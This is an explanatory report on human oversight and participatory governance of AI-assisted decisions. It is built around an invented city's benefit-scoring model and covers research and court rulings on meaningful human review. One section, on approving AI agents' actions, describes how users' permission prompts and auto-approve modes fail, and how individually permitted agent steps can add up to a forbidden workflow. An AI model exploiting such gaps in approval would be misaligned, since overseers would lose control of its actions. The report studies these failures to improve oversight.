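# Participatory governance and continuous oversight of AI-assisted decisions

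## How an AI-assisted decision is made and who is involved

Governments, employers and companies now use artificial intelligence to help make decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, whose claim to investigate and which job applicants to interview. The system produces a score, ranking or recommendation, and an employee usually signs off the result. Participatory governance gives the people affected, or others who speak for them, a share in deciding how the system works and whether the organisation should use it at all. Continuous oversight means that people with the authority to correct, restrict or stop the system monitor it for as long as it runs. A sign-off, by contrast, is a single human approval at a fixed point, either of one decision or of a whole system before it goes into use.

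Oversight came out of engineering, where somebody had to watch the autopilot, and participation developed separately in city planning and the trade unions. In practice, the two depend on each other. The people a system harms may notice a fault before its operators do, but that does them little good unless someone inside the organisation can act on it.

### One application, from form to file

An imaginary city screens 10,000 benefit applications a year (all figures are illustrative). Of these, 300 (3%) contain a serious error, meaning a mistake large enough to change whether the city should pay, or how much. Staff have to get through about 40 applications every working day, and the city has bought a model that scores each one for how likely it is to contain a serious error.

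An applicant who cleans offices for two agencies asks the city for help with her rent. She states her monthly income on the form, and the city checks it against payroll records. One agency reported late, so the records show two months' wages in a single month and don't match her form. The model flags the claim with a high score. A reviewer, the employee who sees the AI output for a single case and can accept or change it, opens the file with the score already on the screen. He could call her and ask for payslips, but he has the rest of the day's files waiting, and he refuses the claim. Her form was correct, so this was a wrongful flag, meaning the system marked a case for investigation or refusal although nothing was wrong with it.

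The letter reaches her a week before the rent is due. If she appeals and wins, the city pays late and may correct the payroll entry. If she does not appeal, perhaps because the letter didn't identify the disputed figure, the city closes her file as a refusal, and nothing in it distinguishes her from an applicant whose form really was wrong. When the developer next trains the model on the city's past cases, it may include hers as an example of a bad application.

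The decision loop is a repeated cycle in which an AI system produces an output, a person or rule acts on it, someone bears the effect, and the results feed back into later decisions. This feedback is easy to overlook. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, warns in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* that organisations risk a "reinforcement bias" when they update their datasets with input that has already gone through a model. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, names predictive policing and credit scoring as fields where such feedback can deepen inequality and make poverty harder to escape.

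*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to the whole picture of a loop. It traces the loop to remote-controlled machines, where sensors send readings to a controller and the controller sends instructions back. In a decision system, the data come from many places, and nobody routinely expects the outcome to return to each of them. This is true of the city, where the cleaning agency never learns what its late report did. But where past files become training data, some information does return. The files record the refusal, but they include the missed rent only if somebody collects that information.

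It is not obvious which step in an AI-assisted process was the decision. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They ask whether the prediction was accurate and fair, whether the recommendation rested on grounds the organisation may use, whether the person who adopted it exercised judgement or acted by reflex, and whether whoever carried it out had the authority to do so and can undo it. They say a reviewer's approval does not shift responsibility away from the organisation that runs the system.

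The law can also treat separate steps as one. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *SCHUFA* ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. This matters to applicants because EU data protection law reserves certain protections for decisions "based solely on automated processing". Wilson and colleagues note that human involvement can take a case outside those protections.

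### Who can see what, and who can change it

Six roles recur around the loop. The table sets them out for the invented city; real powers vary with the contract and the law.

| Role | In the city | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that built the model | Training data and test results; live outcomes only if the city shares them | The model and its updates |
| Deployer | The benefits department, which uses the model to support decisions | All applications, scores, outcomes and appeals; often not the inside of the model | The score that triggers a flag, the instructions to staff, whether to go on using the system |
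| Reviewer | The caseworker | One file and its score | The outcome of that file |
| Affected person | The applicant, and anyone who depends on her income | Her own form and the letter | Her own form; she can also ask for another look |
| Representative | A welfare adviser or claimants' group | The cases people bring in, and any pattern across them | Nothing directly; can argue a case or press for a new rule |
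| Regulator | A data protection or audit authority | Whatever it has the legal power to demand | Can order corrections or impose penalties, within its legal powers |

The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". How much the deployer can change depends on how it obtained the model. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, a customer that uses a proprietary model through the provider's interface controls its own prompts, the material it supplies and the safeguards around the call, but not the training data or the updates. A customer that downloads a model controls nearly everything, but also has to maintain it. A city that uses a proprietary model through the provider's interface can offer claimants a say over the flagging threshold, but may be unable to influence the model's next update.

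In the cleaner's case, different people hold the knowledge and the power. She knows the payroll entry is wrong but can change only her own form. The reviewer can fix her case, but he works one file at a time and cannot tell whether people with two employers are losing out as a group. The department could find out by counting these cases. A welfare adviser might notice the pattern sooner, after seeing four clients with the same letter.

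### In, on and over the loop

Most writing on oversight classifies human involvement by the person's position relative to the loop. In Darapaneni and colleagues' version, a human *in* the loop approves each decision, so in the city a reviewer would clear all 10,000 outcomes before any letter went out. A human *on* the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, so the letters would go out by default while a supervisor watched the queue. A human *over* the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance, perhaps once a quarter.

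None of these three forms of oversight is safe by itself. As the number of cases rises, people who approve each one start to rubber-stamp them, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People who monitor the system lose vigilance, and a manager who reads only totals finds out late about harm to individuals. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend combining the three according to what is at stake, with individual approval for cases that are high-value or involve vulnerable groups.

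Baum and Laux offer a sharper test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect without a human contribution, the human is a "gate" and stands in the loop. If the output goes ahead unless someone prevents or alters it, the human is a "switch" and stands on the loop. Baum and Laux treat these as different kinds of causal role, whereas an older scale of automation levels treats "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the human has limited time to veto" as neighbouring steps. The difference also affects applicants, because when the responsible person is off sick, an applicant's case waits if that person is a gate, but a refusal goes out if that person is a switch.

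By this test, a compulsory sign-off always counts as in the loop, however routine it has become. But according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a sign-off that has become routine provides no oversight.

Beyond this, the terms are not settled. PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020) uses "over the loop" for a user who supervises and can take control when something unexpected happens, as a driver does with satellite navigation. Others would call this "on the loop". Baum and Laux have no "over" category. They class both preset limits and periodic log reviews as "on the loop", and observe that neither can change an individual decision that has already taken effect. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists "human in command" as a third category. An organisation that claims to have a human over the loop therefore tells the public little unless it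 also explains what that person can do and whether they can do it before a decision takes effect.

The term "human in the loop" describes the operator's position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields: aviation, where a user must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where someone must authorise the action; and machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. A pilot shares the danger of a flight, but a reviewer whose decision affects someone else's rent does not risk his own. Wilson and colleagues note that people rarely use "in the loop" to describe those affected by the decision.

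In an example from the PDPC framework, the ride-hailing company Grab chose to run its trip-allocation model with no human in the loop. Its reported reasons were that nobody could review the more than 5,000 allocations it had to make each minute and that a poor allocation seldom endangers life. Drivers' earnings are not among the reported reasons, although the model does take account of drivers' preferences for certain trips and places.

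Read literally, the causal definition could count the cleaner as a human in the loop, since without her form the city would have nothing to decide. Baum and Laux acknowledge that the label depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. But if supplying the data is enough to put somebody in the loop, being in the loop does not measure a person's influence, and the affected person's role has to be described in other terms.

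### What participation means

That vocabulary is older than the current systems. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) traces participatory design, the practice of involving future users in shaping a technology, to labour and workplace-democracy movements that treated design as a question of power. The best-known early projects took place in 1970s Scandinavia, where trade unions worked with researchers on how computers would change their members' jobs.

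Sherry Arnstein advised the US federal housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, before writing *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). The paper defined participation as citizen power and ranked its forms on eight rungs by how far citizens could determine the result. It classed the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as non-participation, because officials put residents on committees to win their support or tried to cure them of their supposed failings. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism, because citizens may hear, speak or advise while officials keep the right to decide. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs. In partnership, they share decisions with officials under rules that neither side can change alone. With delegated power, they hold the dominant authority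 over a programme, and with citizen control, they govern it.

Her cases show how much the rungs differ. At a consultation in New Haven, officials asked a hostile crowd to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, and presented this as participation in planning. In Philadelphia, residents won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until officials had settled any differences with them. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those, residents' anger brought it about.

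In the invented city, a leaflet about the scoring model would count as informing, an online survey as consultation, and two claimants on a large advisory board as placation. If the department needed a joint board's agreement to change the flagging threshold, that would count as partnership.

Arnstein called her ladder a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, calls the ladder obsolete as an analytic tool, partly because it treats more influence as automatically better, when a consultative role sometimes suits the public more than full control. One of Arnstein's own examples supports him, because consultation alone changed a plan in Denver. Planners there assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers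 overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of classes.

Fung replaces the single scale with three questions:

- **Who takes part?** Meetings may be open to anyone, which tends to favour wealthier and better-educated people. Organisers can also recruit from groups that seldom come, select at random, or work with unpaid or professional representatives.
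- **How do they communicate and decide?** Participants may only listen, or state a view at a microphone, or develop one with briefing material and discussion. In some settings they go on to bargain or deliberate towards a joint decision.
- **With what authority?** Taking part may do no more than educate the participants. It may sway public opinion or provide advice. Less often, participants govern jointly with officials, as parents and community members do on Chicago's school councils, or decide outright, as a New England town meeting does.

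The answers can reasonably differ within one system. Fung cites the philosopher John Dewey's remark that the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches. If that is the reason for taking part, a complaint is enough. This applies to the late payroll report, provided the complaint reaches someone who can fix the data. A complaint is not enough for deciding where to set the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of the 300 serious errors but delay more of the 9,700 sound applications, and no expertise settles how many delayed rent payments are acceptable to prevent one overpayment.

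Rahwan proposed "society in the loop" for disputes of this kind, and sums it up as the human in the loop plus a social contract. He argues that a human in the loop can catch a system's misbehaviour and be held to account for it, which works when people share a goal, such as landing a plane safely. When a system has broad effects, society must also agree on how to trade one value against another, and on who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens. He is less definite about how society would reach this agreement. He describes one method, a public survey on dilemmas for self-driving cars, which had gathered more than 30 million decisions. Judged by Fung's questions, the survey involves a very broad group of people, but they only state preferences and have no authority over any car.

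The term "society in the loop" is also now used in ways far from the original idea. *Beyond the Interface* (Mafi, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a video surveillance tool, drawing on 269 points from interviews and focus groups. The paper lists security personnel, local business owners and law enforcement professionals as stakeholder groups, but not the people being filmed.

Mushkani counts a project as participatory only if it has a documented mechanism through which affected people, community representatives or frontline practitioners can influence decisions about the system, from problem definition to oversight. User testing and supplying data or opinions do not qualify without such influence. Among the 131 projects that Mushkani catalogued, mostly from English- and German-language sources, participation occurs most often in framing the problem, evaluating the system or governing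 it, and less often in building and training the model.

Mushkani also separates participation *for* AI from AI *for* participation. If the invented city used a language model to summarise residents' comments on a new park, that would be AI for participation. The residents would have no more control over the model than the cleaner has over the scoring of her claim. The summariser would meet the definition only if residents could influence how it worked, for instance by setting rules for which comments it may leave out.

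## What a human sign-off can and cannot catch

When the city's reviewer refused the cleaner's claim, the department could truthfully tell her that a person had decided it. The value of his sign-off depends on what information he had, how long he had to review it, how hard it would have been for him to disagree with the score, and what the file recorded afterwards.

### Twelve minutes per file

Suppose one reviewer handles all 40 files in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes (the city's figures are illustrative throughout). His screen shows the form, the payroll total and the score, but not that one agency reported late, and a late report looks exactly like undeclared income. To tell them apart, he would have to phone the applicant, wait for her payslips and reopen the file another day.

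Disagreeing with the flag also takes him more work than agreeing, and exposes him to more blame. He can agree and refuse the claim with one click. To pay it despite the flag, he must write a reason and get a supervisor's approval, and if the claim later proves bad, the overpayment is recorded under his name. A wrongful refusal can be held against him only if the applicant appeals. The file records the outcome, his name and the time, but not whether he opened the payroll entries or only read the score, so nobody can tell from it whether he considered a refusal carefully.

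Suppose the model flags 600 applications in a year, and 200 of them contain serious errors. A reviewer who investigated every flag properly could clear the other 400. The reviewer would still miss the 100 serious errors among the 9,400 applications the model passed, unless they examined those too.

A real check needs information, competence, time, authority and independence.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How it fails in the city |
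|---|---|---|
| Information | The evidence behind the score, and some evidence the model didn't use | He sees a payroll total without the payment dates |
| Competence | Knowledge of the benefit rules and of the model's usual mistakes | Nobody has told him that late payroll reports trigger flags |
| Time | Long enough to get what is missing | Twelve minutes won't cover a call and a set of payslips |
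| Authority | Power to change the outcome | A supervisor must approve every payment against a flag |
| Independence | A view of his own, and no penalty for acting on it | He reads the score first, and his manager counts overpayments but not wrongful refusals |

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition by Sterz and colleagues, in which an overseer is effective only with the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. A tired reviewer fails the self-control condition even with full power to intervene.

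In four workshops, Faas and colleagues also asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grades on two sets of 41 test answers. They had 20 minutes for both sets, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were for designing better screens and didn't measure how many wrong grades participants missed. Still, someone told to check everything in too little time will probably choose what to skip, and the employer may never learn how they chose.

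*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. To make the reviewer's judgment more independent, the city could hide the score until he has noted a provisional view, though this would take some of his twelve minutes.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large test of whether professionals correct a biased system, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure, so in February 2023 they had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. As a stand-in for a loan, the same people played a trust game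 in which each received a stake, which then tripled, and decided how much to send back to the lender.

The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI excluded gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy somewhat (from about 92% to 85% in the lending task).

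That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with an AI what it did, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

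Despite the warning, participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. They didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although always following the AI would have earned most of them more money.

Yet the AI's advice changed whom the professionals chose. Working alone, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men over women and disadvantaged Italians.

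Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. Even so, the model's weak influence across the 5,724 choices in the generic group was enough to turn a bias against men into one against women. A department therefore can't assume that reviewers who often disagree with a model are cancelling out its bias.

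The paper's conclusion goes further, saying that participants overrode the fair AI in favour of the kinds of people they preferred. The results only partly support this. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none. The researchers had feared that the AI would help participants act on their prejudices more precisely. There is no sign that it did, but it did not remove those prejudices either.

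Interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals suggest why a warning had so little effect. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out how its decisions or their own had turned out. In the city, a reviewer like this would refuse flagged claims without being ordered to if he believed that the department cared most about overpayments.

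It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a benefits office. Five minutes of sums is a poor substitute for a job. The professionals earned about €6 in the hiring task and €4.40 in the lending task, and they had no manager watching and no other files waiting. They also had to choose one of two people, whereas a caseworker can approve both or refuse both. Participants questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the recommendations. The researchers had too little data to test the models on a separate group of applicants, so the accuracy figures may be too high.

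*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, nevertheless calls for moving away from reliance on individual overseers and for giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Overrides in real offices

Reviewers sometimes catch bad scores. The best-known evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which in 2016 began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a score predicting a child's future risk, to help them decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment and found that call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

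Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared four years of the county's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went to investigation, and the workers reduced that gap to 9%.

These workers knew what the caller had alleged and could weigh it against the score. The city's reviewer has only the payroll total that caused the model's error. The Allegheny studies are evidence that people with their own source of information can correct a score, but they give little reason to expect the same from someone who sees only the model's inputs.

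Human oversight looks weaker in British recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement* describes what the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned from employers about automated hiring tools. Most employers believed that the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to look at the scores and select candidates by hand. The ICO concluded from what it saw that these decisions were in effect fully automated. Managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

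In the regulator's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. She is therefore least likely to give a second look to the candidates who most need it, those the tool has wrongly marked red.

The department can't tell which kind of office this is from the override rate alone. Suppose the city's reviewer overturns 30 of the 600 flags, or 5%. His work might be perfect if only 30 flags were wrongful, but 400 were, so he has let at least 370 wrongful flags through. To tell these situations apart, someone has to check the facts of the cases where he agreed with the model.

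### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. According to Crick's summary in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they often assume people can perform oversight functions that, on the evidence, they can't perform reliably. The requirement then gives false reassurance about a flawed or controversial system. An official who would hesitate to let a poor model refuse benefits may buy it once a caseworker has to sign off on its decisions. The caseworker is also easy to blame when the model fails.

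Green proposes that before a public body adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public should get to review and approve that justification.

Crick sets two other positions beside Green's. Laux (2024) focuses on the organisation rather than the individual reviewer, because the organisation's competence, information and incentives decide whether oversight has any substance. This implies that a bad sign-off may be fixable. Crootof and colleagues (2023) observe that correcting errors is only one of several jobs humans do in these systems. A person may be there to give reasons, answer for the outcome or slow things down, and may do one of these adequately while being poor at catching mistakes, although people in Allegheny did catch some.

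None of this justifies requiring only that a human sign. Laux's approach and the Allegheny results support sign-offs under particular conditions, and Green also asks for evidence that the conditions hold. It is still disputed whether the city may run its model while it finds out if the reviewers are catching errors. Green would require the city to find out first. That is the safer default where a wrongful refusal means someone loses her rent money, although the city could collect the evidence without that risk by running a trial in which the score can't affect any payment.

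The value of a later human check is open to the same doubt. EU law requires online platforms to involve qualified staff in handling complaints after an automated system has moderated a post. According to a 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, it remains unclear whether their involvement brings accountability or is largely symbolic.

### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching and editing files and sending messages. Many agents ask the user's permission before they act. The caseworker signs once per file, but an agent's user may have to answer hundreds of permission requests in a session.

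*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on a mode that approves everything because they didn't want to answer all the prompts. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In the paper's example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

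According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line, and some merely ask whether to allow "this action". Products can reduce the number of prompts by letting users choose "always allow", but this quietly widens what the agent may do. Screening that interrupts only for risky steps could reduce prompts without that loss of security, but the paper found it only in research, not in any commercial product.

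Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Their repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or habit rather than growing trust. This matters if a vendor treats past approvals as a guide to what people want. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of a feedback loop in which careless approvals become training data and reinforce poor oversight.

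A careful user can still miss the danger because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, if the city lets an agent prepare its files, a caseworker might approve a payroll search, then a draft letter, then a change of status to "closed". Each step is within the rules, but together they amount to refusing a claim that nobody has considered as a whole.

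One response is to make the judgement earlier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests a design in which people without a software background write plain-language rules about consequences, and the agent asks only when a rule tells it to. The city could write a rule that no agent may close a file or stop a payment. However, a permission given in advance may not fit a later situation.

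Reviewers can also lose the skills they need over time. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less able the operator is to take over when it fails, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to agents and recommends deliberate pauses, staff rotation, training to recognise fatigue, and work that keeps people's own skills in use. Much of the evidence on agents comes from software developers, whose own work suffers if they approve the wrong command, and there's no reason to expect greater care from a caseworker approving steps in a stranger's claim.

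### When the law counts a human as involved

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Human involvement takes a case outside the article, so organisations may be tempted to add a human sign-off in name only. European guidelines, quoted by the Dutch data protection authority in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

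Courts have had to decide what counts as fabricated human involvement. Uber used software to detect suspected fraud by drivers and deactivated some of their accounts. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each signal from the software and that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The law firm De Clercq reports that the court therefore found "meaningful human intervention".

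The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023 (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796). According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, Uber maintained that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but did not show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The barristers' chambers Fountain Court explains that the decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and the drivers' rights under Article 22 applied. The appeal court looked for proof that the reviewers had done something, rather than accepting a description of the procedure as the lower court had. An employer that records only the reviewer's name and the time of sign-off would struggle to provide that proof.

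That judgment is separate from the fine of almost €825 million that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026, though people sometimes confuse the two. The fine was for deactivations between 2018 and 2022. It was not based on token review, because the authority found a complete absence of human intervention, as *Automated decisions* (2026) explains. That page is by CNIL, the French regulator, which had received the drivers' complaint. Uber has appealed, and as of October there was no final judicial decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

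The UK has now written the test into Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The ICO asks whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the scoring model doesn't count, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular candidate. In the traffic-light case, the rejections of the red candidates are solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button each time. An employer must either involve a person meaningfully in every candidate's decision or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

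Those safeguards are in Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026. Huq (2026) lists them in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*: information about the decision, and the chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. They do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, even when AI materially influenced it.

If the city were in the UK, the cleaner's protection would depend on how the reviewer used the score, which she can't observe. If he merely copied it, the law would treat her refusal as automated and Article 22C would protect her, but if he gave it real thought, those particular safeguards would not apply, even though he relied on the same wrong payroll total. The department decides which description to put on the file, and "reviewed by an officer" is the less burdensome one. A token review doesn't remove the protection in law,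 but it does in practice unless someone challenges the label and obtains the evidence. The Uber drivers did so on appeal, two years after losing at first instance.

Huq argues that an older rule of public law fills part of the gap. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, an education minister ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools, because he doubted that it could select pupils for them in time. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had considered the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could manage an adequate selection without the teachers' cooperation. In Huq's view, an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should likewise check the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case.

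This would help the cleaner, because the fault was in how the model handled late payroll reports. But it is Huq's argument about how courts should apply *Tameside*, and the threshold is high, since a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision.

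Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the subject in September 2026. Crick quotes its view that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", and reports that it wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, who is chief scientific adviser to a UK government department but was writing personally, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) recommends a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. These are proposals to the government and do not change the Article 22C threshold.

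Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that only support a person's decision, so the duty still applies when a person reviews the output. According to Crick's summary, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and, where appropriate, disregard, override or stop an output. The duty is not yet in force for most such systems. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

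When it does apply, awareness may be the weakest of these requirements. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's generic group knew that their AI took gender and nationality into account, and they were free to reject any of its recommendations. They still chose fewer women than colleagues who had no AI.

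## How continuous oversight works

None of those professionals could have found the bias in their own work, because each of them made only 12 choices. The researchers found it by combining 5,724 choices. Continuous oversight means doing this kind of counting routinely.

### From one patient to the whole hospital

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a control loop, like a thermostat regulating a room's temperature. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide what to do, and intervene. They then keep monitoring to see whether the intervention worked. They detect problems during the monitoring step, by gathering clues until they have enough evidence to act. They can fail because a clue never reaches them, or because they overlook or misread it. The city's reviewer fails in the first way, because the clue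 about the late payroll report never arrives.

The main example is an imaginary hospital with a tool that searches head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability. A radiologist notices that the tool has misread a scan, judges this a risk to the patient and changes the report, which settles the matter for that patient. Meanwhile, a dashboard adds up the tool's errors for a clinical safety officer, who looks for patterns and considers whether patients are getting too much treatment or too little. If there is a pattern, the radiology governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor.

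Gaube and colleagues sort oversight into layers. Real-time oversight means dealing with single outputs before they do harm, as the radiologist does. In systemic oversight, people review results over days or weeks and respond more broadly by retraining the model, redesigning the task or changing how staff work. Compliance oversight means enforcing the law and the contract, for instance when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand that the developer retrain the model. One person can work in two layers, as when the radiologist corrects a report and also tells the safety officer that the same mistake keeps turning up.

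The arrangement depends on that second message, because a correction that stays in the patient's file helps nobody else. In the invented city, a reviewer who pays a claim despite a flag would have to record why ("late payroll report") in a form that an analyst can count. The analyst would take the count to the head of benefits, who can change how the department uses the score and would pass the count on to the developer, who can change the model. Information should also pass back down to reviewers. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers read the signs correctly.

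The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar and is still a proposal. The people who proposed it turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This showed that people can use the template to find gaps in a plan, but it did not test whether organisations with all three layers harm fewer people.

### What changes after approval

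A department that approves a model in January may be running a different system by June, although nobody decided to change it. In the city, a warehouse closes and its former workers apply for help, with redundancy payments of a kind that was rare in the model's training data. The council raises the income limit, so some of the "errors" in the training data would no longer affect anyone's entitlement. The company that handles payroll records moves its reporting date, and more reports arrive late. The developer releases a new version of the model.

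Decisions can also change because staff work differently, even if the model is the same as on the day it was approved. After a few months in which most scores looked sensible, reviewers may stop phoning applicants. A new manager may set a target for overpayments.

Engineers call a model's loss of accuracy over time "model drift". Gaube and colleagues point out that some signs of drift appear only in aggregate or are spread across different parts of a system. A reviewer can therefore miss them even after reading every file carefully.

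### Ten weeks or two years

In the city's case, a fifth of applicants, 2,000 a year, have more than one employer (all figures are again illustrative). The model has been wrongly flagging 5% of their applications. After the payroll company moves its reporting date, the rate rises to 8%, which means 60 more wrongful flags a year.

Some weeks are bad by chance, so the city needs enough cases to tell a real rise from bad luck. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual formula for the number of cases gives:

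n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) ÷ 0.03]² ≈ 380

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the two chances the city has chosen. The square roots measure how much results vary at the old and new rates, and 0.03 is the size of the rise. Among 380 applications from this group, the city would expect 19 wrongful flags at the old rate and about 30 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at 27.

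If the department pools its records, it collects about 38 applications a week from the group and reaches 380 in ten weeks. By then the change has produced about 12 extra wrongful flags.

If the city had ten reviewers instead of one, each would handle 20 applications a week and have two hours for every file. Each would see four applications a week from people with more than one employer, and would need 95 weeks to see 380 of them. In those two years, the worse model would produce about 110 extra wrongful flags across the city. With more time per file, a good reviewer could correct many of these flags, but the extra time would hardly help anyone notice that the model had become worse, because nobody would be comparing the thousands of approvals with one another.

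Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6.5% would take about 1,400 cases. The calculation also assumes that the old rate is known. A department with no reliable figure from before the change would have to compare two samples of more than 800 cases each, which is a good reason to start measuring before the system goes live.

All this assumes that the city knows which flags were wrongful, but its files don't show that. To find out, somebody has to phone the flagged applicants and look at their payslips, whatever the reviewer decided. For this group, that means checking three or four files a week, which is manageable.

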